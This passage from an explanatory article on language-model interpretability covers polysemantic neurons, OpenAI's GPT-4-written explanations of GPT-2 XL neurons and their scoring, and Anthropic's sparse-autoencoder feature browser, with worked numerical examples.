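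With the new models, the researchers made their first real progress in understanding the early MLP layers. They found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In the middle layers, one neuron fires on numbers only when they count people. Neurons in the late layers help to spell out words that consist of several tokens. One fires on "n" and promotes "app", the next piece of "nappies".

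SoLU on its own made the models much worse, about as good as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored normal performance by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales the whole list of activations to a standard spread, but they came to suspect that it was also letting superposition back in. LayerNorm gives the same output if every activation is divided by ten. When SoLU shrinks a concept that is spread over many neurons, LayerNorm can therefore restore it, as long as no single neuron dominates the list.

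One of the researchers checked this on a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples from across the activation range, some by their activation before LayerNorm and some by their activation after it. Unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm, mainly at low activations. The check was informal and he knew which examples were which, but the difference was large enough to convince the team.

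This affects Neuroscope because many of its models use SoLU. For these models, Nanda, who co-wrote the SoLU paper, defines a neuron's activation as its value before LayerNorm, though he is unsure this is the right choice. The pages for these neurons therefore show the tidier values, while the rest of the model receives the rescaled ones.

Elhage and colleagues later added a warning about this measure to their paper. They had hoped that neurons with consistent top examples would usually be monosemantic across their full activation range, but further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to have clean strong activations. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore good evidence only about the neurons' strongest activations.

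### Why sparsity alone does not give each concept a neuron

Bricken and colleagues took competition between neurons to its limit by training models in which only one neuron can be active at a time. Such a model can't represent a concept as a combination of several neurons, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Their explanation uses the earlier example of one on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts. Each concept, A, B, C or D, has its own next token. The model has to assign probabilities to the four tokens based only on whether the neuron is on. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token.

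Suppose the neuron fires only for A. When it is on, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has a loss of zero. When it is off, three tokens are equally likely, so the right one gets a probability of 1/3 and the loss is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the neuron fires for both A and B instead, two tokens are equally likely whether it is on or off, so the loss is always ln 2, or about 0.69.

| Concept present | Loss if the neuron fires for A only | Loss if it fires for A and B |
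|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.69 |
| B | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| C | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| D | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Average | (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The polysemantic neuron has the lower loss, so training favours it. Its output no longer identifies A with certainty, but it allows a better estimate in the other three cases. Its page would show a mixture of A and B, and no rotation or combination of neurons would separate them, because the layer doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the two.

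The comparison depends on how common the concepts are. If A were present half the time and the other three a sixth of the time each, a neuron for A alone would have an average loss of 0.55, compared with 0.61 for a neuron that fires for A and B. A common enough concept can therefore have its own neuron, which is consistent with the discovery of context neurons for whole languages.

The loss function matters too. Bricken and colleagues note that the two arrangements can do equally well under squared error, but language models train on the logarithmic loss in the table. They concluded that no change of architecture would make such a model fully monosemantic, so instead of redesigning the model, they trained a separate network on its activations, using squared error.

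## OpenAI's 2023 project to explain every neuron in GPT-2

Neuroscope's readers had to study 20 passages per neuron and think of a description themselves. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, to write the descriptions. In May 2023 they published an explanation for every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, which has 307,200 of these neurons across 48 layers of 6,400 each. Every explanation has a score for how well it predicts the neuron's activations. Nick Cammarata, who had earlier studied the curve detectors in InceptionV1, had the initial idea.

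The team put the results online in a neuron viewer with a page for each neuron. OpenAI also released more data per neuron than Neuroscope shows. Besides the top examples, the data includes random samples from several levels of activation, a sample of ordinary text, and lists of the neurons in earlier and later layers most strongly connected to the neuron in question.

### Explain, predict, score

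Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure, which they later tried to improve:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and record every neuron's activation on every token.
2. For one neuron, pick the five excerpts with the highest activations. Give them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens and activations, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
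3. Give the explanation to a second copy of GPT-4, called the simulator, together with excerpts that the explainer did not see. The simulator predicts the neuron's activation on each token without access to the real values.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the explanation score.

A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and 0 means that the two have no linear relation. The score doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged.

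Suppose a neuron responds strongly to "Lyon" and weakly to a few other words, and GPT-4 explains it as "French cities". The table shows invented activations for a six-token excerpt, with the predictions a simulator might make from this explanation and from a narrower one.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "French cities" | Predicted from "the city of Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
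| train | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| to | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lyon | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris | 2 | 9 | 0 |

The real activations have a mean of 2 and the first set of predictions has a mean of 3. To get the correlation, we subtract each mean from its column, multiply the two columns row by row and add the products, which gives 63. We then divide by the square root of 62 × 108, where 62 and 108 are the sums of the squared differences from the mean in the two columns. The result is 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the narrower explanation.

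The broad explanation loses points only because the excerpt contains "Paris". If the sentence ended in "early" instead, both explanations would lead to the same predictions and score.

The choice of excerpts for scoring therefore matters, and random text alone is a poor choice because most neurons are rarely active. Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mix of five top-activating excerpts and five random ones.

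The team also had a second, more direct score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call the gold standard. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones inside GPT-2 and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. For comparison, they also fixed the neuron at its average activation. If the simulated values change the output by 0.02 and the average changes it by 0.10, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 0.8. This takes a lot of computing, so the team mostly used the correlation, which turned out to be a reasonable substitute. They also confirmed that people prefer the explanations with higher scores, because one copy of GPT-4 might have written explanations that helped the other predict activations but meant nothing to a human reader.

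### Most explanations scored poorly

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, but that more than 1,000 neurons had a score of at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700, which is less than 0.6% of the total. The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024), which reused the project's data. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. This means a correlation above about 0.71, because the share of variance is the square of the correlation.

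OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as "not very interesting". Explanation scores fell in deeper layers, and Lee and colleagues found that most of the 1,000 best-explained neurons are in the first few layers. To find neurons that do more than recognise a word, OpenAI's researchers compared GPT-4's explanations with a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation on each token. The table can't account for context, so a neuron whose activations it predicts badly may be responding to something beyond the current token. This way, they found neurons that respond to similes.

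Pichat and colleagues list other neurons from the project that depend on context. One responds to "had" when the sentence describes how things could have been different, and another responds to "together" only when it follows "get". A third responds when something breaks a sequence, as in "1, 2, 3, 5". OpenAI also reported many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not explain well.

OpenAI hoped that explanations would improve as models did. Scores rose slowly with the capability of the model writing the explanations, but fell sharply as the model being explained grew. This was discouraging because OpenAI eventually wanted to interpret its largest models, and the difficulty seemed to grow faster than GPT-4's successors could make up for. OpenAI suggested that larger models may score worse because their later layers are harder to explain.

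### Are the neurons or the tools to blame?

Neurons that respond to several concepts would produce low scores, since a short explanation can cover only some of what activates them. The project's best evidence for this comes from a search for other directions in the same layer. The search starts with a random weight for each neuron. GPT-4 explains the resulting direction and simulates its activations, as it would for a neuron. An optimiser then keeps the simulated activations fixed and adjusts the weights so that the direction's real activations match them more closely. The two steps repeat with a new explanation each time.

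Atkinson and Feucht report that in layer 10, the directions from this search averaged 0.718 on the mixture of top and random excerpts, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. The explainer, the simulator and the length of the explanations were the same for both. GPT-4 could therefore describe some directions in this layer well, which suggests that the neurons' low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves.

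The comparison favors the directions, however, because the search selects them for their scores, while the neurons weren't selected that way. With 6,400 adjustable weights, the search may find directions that are easy to describe but that GPT-2 uses little. A few high-scoring directions also don't prove that everything in the layer has a short description.

Later methods write several descriptions for each neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), for example, gives neuron 3815 in the last layer of GPT-2 XL separate descriptions for quantities, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. *NeuronScope* (2026) also splits each explanation into several meanings, then revises them using the neuron's activations. In three open-source models, its explanations correlated better with real activations than single explanations written in one pass. Both results are consistent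 with neurons being polysemantic, but a longer, repeatedly revised description might also score higher for a neuron with one complicated meaning.

GPT-4 was also an imperfect explainer. Explanations by human contractors scored higher, and so did GPT-4's own after OpenAI asked it to think of counterexamples and revised the explanations according to the neuron's activations on them. But the human explanations had low scores as well, so matching human performance would not have solved the problem. (A later pipeline did write descriptions for Llama neurons that scored slightly above human ones.)

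Lee and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's prompt was causing the poor explanations. The prompt put a number after every token, which made the text long and hard to follow. Their simplest alternative showed the excerpt as ordinary text, followed by a list of the tokens with high activations. When GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, this raised the average score for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 the average went from 0.121 to 0.124, which is within the margin of error. The explanations from both models were still poor.

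Some good explanations may have received low scores because of the simulator. Five researchers on Lee's team rated explanations from 1 to 5 after looking at each neuron's page in OpenAI's viewer, without knowing which prompt had produced which explanation. They rated explanations only for neurons with an original score above 0.35. GPT-4's explanations from OpenAI's prompt had an average rating of 4.4, but for neurons chosen in the same way, such explanations had an average score of only 0.23. Lee and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator, which probably explains part of the drop from 0.35. Selecting neurons for a high first score would also make the second score lower than the first on average. The raters may also have been too generous, since a viewer page draws attention to the strongest activations, where a neuron is easiest to label.

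Data from the first two layers of GPT-2 XL support this last point. For each neuron, Pichat and colleagues ranked the 100 tokens with the highest average activations and measured how similar in meaning each token was to the next one in the ranking. In the first layer, similarity averaged 0.38 over the whole ranking and rose to about 0.48 at the top. The trend was weak and statistically significant for only about a third of the layer's neurons. Still, it suggests that an explanation based on a neuron's five top excerpts describes a more uniform set of tokens than the neuron responds to. Bills and colleagues had found that including excerpts with weaker activations lowered the scores.

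Some neurons may have a single meaning that is hard to express in a short sentence about the input. One neuron in GPT-2 XL is active when the next token is likely to be "from". The preceding words could be "far", "different" or "suffer", which look unrelated unless one considers what comes next. Other concepts may have no human name. Barez and colleagues do not require a concept to have a natural human description, as long as it carries the same information in different contexts. A neuron for such a concept would be monosemantic, but both GPT-4 and a human would probably explain it poorly.

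English is also imprecise. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the explanations, for example in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include mozzarella. It is also unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. If the simulator's predictions rely on the wrong reading, the score drops even if the explainer identified the neuron's behavior correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be a better medium.

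We can't determine from an average score of 0.15 how much each of these causes contributed. The tools were probably not the only cause, given the results of the direction search, and the neurons probably weren't either, since better explainers and revised explanations raised the scores. A low score for any one neuron means only that this simulator couldn't predict the neuron's activations well from this explainer's short description.

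A neuron's label can score highly even when the neuron has more than one meaning. *DUNE* (2026) splits the neurons of a small Gemma model into more specific parts. One neuron's label scored 0.93 on an automated test, but the neuron responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

### What a good explanation leaves out

OpenAI listed four limitations of the method:

- Short explanations may be unable to describe complex behaviour, including that of highly polysemantic neurons and of neurons for concepts that people don't understand or have no words for.
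- The explanations cover only what activates a neuron and ignore its effects. A neuron that is active on periods might tell later layers to capitalise the next word, or it might help to count sentences.
- The method doesn't examine how the network produces the activations. Even a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation, which may not hold on unusual text.
- The procedure needs a lot of computing power.

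Huang and colleagues checked the best explanations for errors and tested whether the neurons they described affected the model's behaviour. They randomly chose 300 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that mention the concept and on no others.

For the "all" part, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one in a sentence. For the "only" part, they searched a large body of text for passages that activate the neuron, then asked GPT-3.5 whether the activating words fit the explanation. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

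The neurons were active on 64% of the sentences that fitted their explanations, which measures sensitivity, or how often a unit fires when the concept is present. When a neuron was active, the text fitted its explanation only 50% of the time, which measures specificity. Huang and colleagues call these figures precision and recall, respectively, because they are judging the explanation's predictions rather than the neuron as a detector. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56 out of 1. It was zero when they paired explanations with random neurons, so the explanations did contain real information.

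One neuron, explained as "days of the week", was active on a sentence about a class on Wednesday and on one about the Declaration of Independence, but not on one that began with "Thursday". Another, supposedly for colours, responded to violet, pink and a sentence about a woman opening a bakery, but not to magenta.

The test is stricter than OpenAI's claim. OpenAI said that an explanation with a score of 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", while Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. Some of the errors they found could therefore come from the lower part of the activation range, which OpenAI had not claimed to explain. But readers of the viewer would see only the explanation "days of the week", and might reasonably expect the neuron to respond to Thursday.

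### How a wrong explanation gets a high score

Among the 300 neurons, explanations with higher scores did not have fewer errors; the correlation between score and F1 was −0.1. All the scores were at least 0.8, so there was little variation to compare, but Huang and colleagues also show how the scoring could miss serious errors.

Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring uses the five excerpts with the highest activations and five random ones. The top five will all contain "2000", so the simulator gets those right. The error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in an excerpt, most likely one of the random five. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the random five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the explanation could get a perfect score more than 99% of the time. Huang and colleagues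 instead generate sentences from the explanation itself. About half of these would contain "2001", which would make the error obvious.

This favours explanations that are too broad, and the OpenAI team had noticed many of these in its own results. In an example from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, a simulator given a broad explanation can predict activity on the word "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation.

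### Changing the neurons

A neuron can respond reliably to a concept without affecting how the model uses that concept. To test for an effect, Huang and colleagues copied activations from one prompt to another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If the model relies on one neuron for the year, copying that neuron's activation from the first prompt into the second should change the second answer to 2001.

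The researchers tested groups of neurons whose explanations were about numbers, verbs, time expressions or locations. About 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the total, have such explanations. The tasks included converting units, choosing the right verb tense and naming capital cities. For each task, the researchers ranked the neurons in three ways and copied the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. One ranking used GPT-4's explanation scores, another was random, and the third started with the neurons that were most active on the relevant words and least active on others.

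Neurons ranked by GPT-4's scores changed the answers about as often as random neurons did, except for numbers. There they did better, but still far worse than neurons ranked by their activity on the relevant words. So for someone who wanted to edit how the model handles verb tense, using the explanations to choose neurons would have been little better than choosing at random.

The activity ranking's success shows that some neurons in these layers carry the concepts and that a simple method can find them, so the explanations are partly responsible for the failure. But the effective groups were large. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in the activity ranking (1,280 neurons) accounted for 80% of the effect. In the middle and later layers, the researchers had to change several consecutive layers at once to affect the answers. They found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

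Huang and colleagues also tested several neurons together, and the results agreed with their other findings. They trained a simple classifier to recognise a concept from the activations of 16 neurons with similar explanations, and it reached an F1 of 0.73. A classifier using 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, which suggests that information about these concepts is spread widely over the layer. They concluded that single neurons are not the best unit for understanding a model's behaviour.

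Researchers kept using OpenAI's method nonetheless. Anthropic applied the same scoring to dictionary features later in 2023, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that most work on automated interpretability builds on OpenAI's method. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page describes a version that Johnny Lin adapted for newer models. One label on that page, written by GPT-4 Turbo, begins with "terms and contexts related to".

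## Anthropic's 2023 feature browser for a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts the activations of an MLP layer into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Each entry in the list is a dictionary feature. In October 2023 the team published a browser for the features of a one-layer language model, along with a browser for the model's 512 neurons, so readers could compare features and neurons from the same layer.

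### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder calculates the feature activations from the neuron activations:

f = ReLU(E(x − d) + e)

Here x is the list of 512 neuron activations and f is the list of feature activations, with 4,096 features in the dictionary the team studied most closely. The matrix E has a row of 512 weights for each feature. The encoder subtracts the offset d from the neuron activations, and the biases in e raise or lower each feature's sum before the ReLU.

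The decoder then rebuilds the neuron activations:

r = Df + d

Each column of D is one feature's direction, the pattern of neuron activations that the feature adds to the reconstruction r. If only two features are active, with activations of 3 and 1, then r is three times the first feature's direction plus the second feature's direction plus d.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise this loss, averaged over the data:

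‖x − r‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f₄₀₉₆)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Every feature direction has a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, the network could halve its activations and double the lengths of its directions, which would lower the penalty without reducing the number of active features.

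The penalty is necessary because 4,096 directions in a 512-dimensional space can produce the same activations in infinitely many ways. In the two-neuron layer, which has directions for Korean text (A), HTTP requests (B) and citations (C), a citation of strength 1 has the activations (0.71, 0.71). The decoder can rebuild these from 0.71 of A plus 0.71 of B, at a penalty of 1.41λ, or from 1 of C, at a penalty of λ. Both have zero reconstruction error, so the smaller penalty gives C the lower total loss.

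Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful methods than sparse autoencoders for finding sparse descriptions, but they worried that such methods might recover information from the activations that the language model can't access. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is only a matrix followed by a ReLU, much like the model's MLP layer. Sparse autoencoders can also be trained on very large datasets. The team trained theirs on 8 billion lists of activations and found that more data made the features look sharper.

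### Separating the three concepts

Suppose the autoencoder for the two-neuron layer has learned the directions A, B and C, with an offset of zero. Its encoder weights are (1, −1) for A and (−1, 1) for B, both without a bias, and (2.414, 2.414) for C, with a bias of −2.414.

For a Korean text of strength 1, the neurons have activations (1, 0). Feature A's sum is 1, feature B's is −1, which the ReLU turns into zero, and feature C's is 2.414 − 2.414 = 0. For a citation of strength 1, the two neurons' contributions cancel in the sums for A and B, and the sum for C is 2.414 × 1.414 − 2.414 = 1. The table applies the same calculation to the six earlier inputs and to a new one in which A and B occur together.

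| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean news story | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Korean recipe | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Long HTTP request | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Short HTTP request | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Reference list | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 2.02 |
| Single citation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| HTTP request containing Korean text | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.41 |

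On the first six inputs, each feature responds to one concept. A browser for these features would have separate pages for Korean text, HTTP requests and citations. Citations had no page of their own when each page showed a neuron.

For the last input, the encoder wrongly leaves features A and B inactive and activates feature C, even though the input contains no citation. No encoder could avoid this error, because a citation of strength 1.41 produces exactly the same neuron activations. The sparsity penalty also favors the wrong answer, since it is 1.41λ for C alone and 2λ for the correct combination. If the dataset contained this input, it would appear first on the page for citations.

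Feature C's activation also measures strength poorly. The reference list has a strength of 1.3 but an activation of 2.02, and any citation weaker than about 0.71 has an activation of zero. The negative bias keeps C inactive on Korean texts, and the large weights offset that bias only at a strength of 1.

The encoder weights for A differ from A's direction, which is (1, 0). If the encoder used the direction itself, every citation of strength 1 would produce a false reading of 0.71 on feature A. The negative weight on neuron 2 removes this false reading. In the autoencoders that Bricken and colleagues trained, features with similar directions also had encoder weights that tilted away from each other, which reduced false readings. The top examples on a feature's page therefore depend on its encoder weights, while its effects on the output depend on its direction.

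### A page for the whole activation range

The browser covers 90 dictionaries, the largest of which has 131,072 features. A name such as A/1/3450 identifies the language model, the dictionary and the feature, in that order. The two models differ only in their random starting weights. Bricken and colleagues mention features for DNA sequences, legal language and nutrition statements among the 4,096 in dictionary A/1.

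Each page lists the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely, and shows examples from a sample of 100 million tokens. Each example is a token with four tokens on either side, far less context than Neuroscope's passages give. Underlines in two colours mark the tokens that the model predicts better or worse after ablating the feature, which means setting its activation to zero and running the rest of the model again. OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 neurons had left out effects like these.

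Users can search the features or sort them randomly to get an unbiased sample. A separate view shows 25 texts with every feature that is active on each token. This view also helps users notice combinations of features, which they can easily miss when reading separate feature pages.

The most important change from Neuroscope was the choice of examples. Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and a unit's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them, because a polysemantic neuron can look monosemantic when only its highest activations are shown. Anthropic has kept this approach. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe pages that show how a unit activates across the full data as an essential tool for studying both features and neurons, and apply the idea to attention heads, the components of an attention layer.

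Equal intervals can still mislead readers about how often a unit responds to something. Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 tokens and its highest activation is 11. If 9,000 of those activations are below 1, a page with ten examples from each interval takes only 9% of its examples from the range that contains 90% of the activations. A reader would hardly notice if most of the weak activations had nothing to do with the label. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes this objection to Anthropic's browser for a later model and argues that the page should show each interval's share of the activations. In its own scoring, EleutherAI later sampled instead from deciles, which are ten groups with equal numbers of activations.

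Bricken and colleagues partly answer this objection. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, so a label that is right for the strong activations describes the feature when it affects the output most. Many weak activations can still add up, though, and this relationship is less certain in deeper models.

Browsing led to some unplanned discoveries. The team noticed several features for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. One of them, A/1/1544, seemed to follow no rule. The team got a clue from its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Its top examples all contained stretches that decode into readable text, whereas the top examples of two other base64 features contained none.

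Another feature fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and predicts the full stop that follows. It is active on 0.02% of tokens, which indicates how much scientific writing the Pile contains.

Readers can follow the output lists from one feature's page to another. In the smallest dictionary, one feature fires on words in capitals and another on underscores. Each raises the probability of tokens that activate the other, so together they help the model write variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. The two features interact only through the text the model produces, so the model didn't learn them as a connected mechanism.

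### The Arabic-script feature

Feature A/1/3450 responds to Arabic script, the script used for Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. Bricken and colleagues studied it in detail partly because a program can recognise the script from its character codes, so no human or language model has to judge each example.

"Towards Monosemanticity" tests the specificity of its Arabic-script feature by measuring how much of the text on which the feature fires is in Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, an increase of about 620 times. The share is only 25% when the feature is barely active, but 98% when its activation is above 5.

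Weak activations on other text could mean that the feature's direction or encoder weights are slightly wrong. In the two-neuron layer, changing the encoder weights of feature A, the Korean-text feature, from (1, −1) to (1, −0.9) makes it activate at 0.07 on a single citation. The top of the page would look the same, and citations would appear only among the weakest activations.

A/1/3450 is less sensitive than it is specific. It doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another Arabic feature does. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and A/1/3450 usually fires only on the last one, while a different feature responds to the first. A reader who wanted to find all the Arabic text would therefore need the pages for several features. Over 40 million tokens, A/1/3450's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the automatic measure of Arabic script.

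The feature's effects on the model's output are also consistent with its label. Because the model has only one layer, the researchers could approximate the feature's effect on every token in the vocabulary by multiplying its direction by the weights that lead to the output. Most effects were close to zero, but Arabic characters and parts of characters formed a separate group with strong positive effects. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text and slightly better at predicting punctuation that other scripts share. When the researchers prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed activation, the model generated text that matched the label.

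These tests are stronger evidence than a list of top examples, because the autoencoder learned only from the layer's activations, not from their effects on the output. A direction that merely reflected a pattern in the text would not be expected to promote the right tokens.

Readers of the neuron browser would have had almost no chance of finding this concept. Arabic script hardly appears among any neuron's top examples. The neuron whose activations correlate best with the feature, number 489, responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic accounts for only a small fraction of its activations, and its output list includes Russian and Korean tokens. Languages can share a neuron with little interference because a passage is rarely in two languages at once. The feature's direction has weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons, and the three largest by that measure are negative.

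*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists neurons in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, with labels such as "Arabic phrases". Several of these neurons separated Arabic from the other languages perfectly on the paper's test, though the test covers a limited set of prompts and the neurons may respond to other things elsewhere. Still, the 2023 study may have found no Arabic neuron largely because its model had only 512 neurons for everything it represented.

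Three more features got the same detailed treatment:

- The DNA feature fires on long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. Its correlation with an automatic test for DNA was 0.8, and when the two disagreed, the feature was usually right, because the test missed sequences that contained spaces.
- The Hebrew feature had a correlation of 0.55 with the test for its script. Like the Arabic feature, it leaves some parts of characters to another feature.
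- The base64 feature had a correlation of only 0.38. The researchers think the test was too broad, since it also counted hexadecimal strings, which have a feature of their own.

The team says it picked these four because they were easy to analyse. A feature for texts about fantasy games would be much harder to test this way. All four have a close counterpart in the second model, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

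### How features compared with neurons

To find out whether ordinary features are as interpretable as these four, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He came up with an interpretation of each one based on its examples and output effects. He then gave points for his confidence in the interpretation, its specificity, and how well it agreed with the examples and the output. The maximum score was 14, and the team considered features scoring above about 8 quite interpretable.

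He scored each activation interval separately, so a unit couldn't score well on its top examples alone. He scored 412 intervals across 162 units. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature interval scored 12. Among the features, the interpretations fit high-activation intervals better than low-activation ones.

The gap is very large, but the scores come from one annotator, Jermyn, who was also working on the project. Hiding the source of each unit helps only if the annotator can't infer it from the examples, and one who expects neurons to look mixed might guess correctly. A score of zero shows only that Jermyn didn't find a coherent meaning in the time he spent, not that the neuron has none.

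Two automated tests covered more features and neurons. In one, Anthropic's Claude 2 read 49 examples of when a feature or neuron was active or inactive, along with the tokens it most affected, and wrote an explanation. Claude 2 then used the explanation to predict activations on 60 new examples of nine tokens each. This method adapts OpenAI's explanation scoring, mainly by drawing examples from the whole activation range and by comparing the order of the predicted and real activations instead of their exact values. Features scored significantly higher than neurons.

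For the other test, Claude received the same explanation and a list of 100 tokens. Half were tokens the unit strongly promotes, excluding the ten Claude had seen when writing the explanation, and half were random. Claude had to decide which tokens were likely to follow when the unit was active. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The medians were 74% and 53%, so for a typical neuron, predictions based on the explanation were barely better than guessing.

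The output test is more persuasive than the activation test because dictionary features from a copy of the model with shuffled weights did no better than chance on it. On the activation test, these features had a higher median score than features from the original model, because many of them fire on a single token and are therefore trivial to explain.

The activation results also depend on how common active examples are in the test. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each example by how often its kind occurs in ordinary text, many features scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed much less. This is because features are rarely active. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000 and Claude wrongly predicts activity on 1% of the other tokens, there are about 100 false alarms for every token on which the feature fires, even if the explanation is broadly right. The team therefore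 considered the weighted scores too harsh on features. Explanations that almost always predict zero also score well under this weighting.

All of these comparisons start with an explanation written by a person or a language model, so a low score may reflect a bad explanation. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, say that researchers still hadn't agreed on a benchmark for interpretability. This uncertainty affects the 2023 study's absolute scores more than its comparison of features with neurons, since both went through the same procedure. It would explain the gap between them only if the procedure suited features better for some reason other than their being easier to understand.

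### Missing features and missing performance

Of the 4,096 features, 168 were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers could interpret almost none of these 292 and suspected that they were accidental products of training the autoencoder. They left both groups out of the comparison with neurons. Together the groups make up about 11% of the dictionary, too few to explain most of the gap.

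At four points during training, the team tried to revive dead features, those that had not fired in the last 12,500 steps. It reset each one's weights to match an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. This increased the number of features that seemed interpretable but also caused sudden jumps in the loss.

Bricken and colleagues tested how much of the MLP layer the dictionary captured by replacing the real neuron activations with the reconstruction and running the rest of the model. They compared the resulting prediction loss with the loss when all the neurons were set to zero. If the loss were 3.00 for the intact model, 4.00 with the neurons set to zero and 3.21 with the reconstruction, the reconstruction would recover 0.79 of the 1.00 that the layer contributes, or 79%. The dictionary with 4,096 features did recover 79%, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

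The team thinks these percentages overstate the quality of the reconstruction. A model trained with an MLP layer does especially badly without it, which makes any replacement look good. The researchers reached similar percentages by training a new model with only a small MLP layer. The last few per cent may also depend on a very large number of rare features. And the reconstruction uses every active feature, including those nobody can interpret, so the 79% doesn't measure how much of the layer people understand.

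In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda repeated the main experiment on a different one-layer model. Many of his features were interpretable too. None were dead, but more than half belonged to a group that fired very rarely. Nearly all the features in this group had almost the same encoder weights, and 95% of the group fired on one input. He couldn't work out what they responded to. When he prevented the autoencoder from using their shared direction, a similar group formed around another one.

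Nanda found that 92% of the features were spread over more than ten neurons. A single neuron could account for just 4% of them, and a group of two to ten neurons for another 4%. He had expected most features to involve only a few neurons. Adding up three neurons had been enough to identify "social security" in the Pythia models, but if Nanda's result is typical, readers could rarely reconstruct a feature by opening a few neuron pages side by side.

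Nanda also measured the cosine similarity between each feature's encoder weights and its direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median was only 0.5. In the two-neuron layer, feature A has encoder weights (1, −1) and direction (1, 0), so its similarity is 0.71.

### The parallel result on Pythia-70M

A separate group, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), had reached similar conclusions a few weeks earlier on models with several layers, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Training an autoencoder took less than an hour on one GPU.

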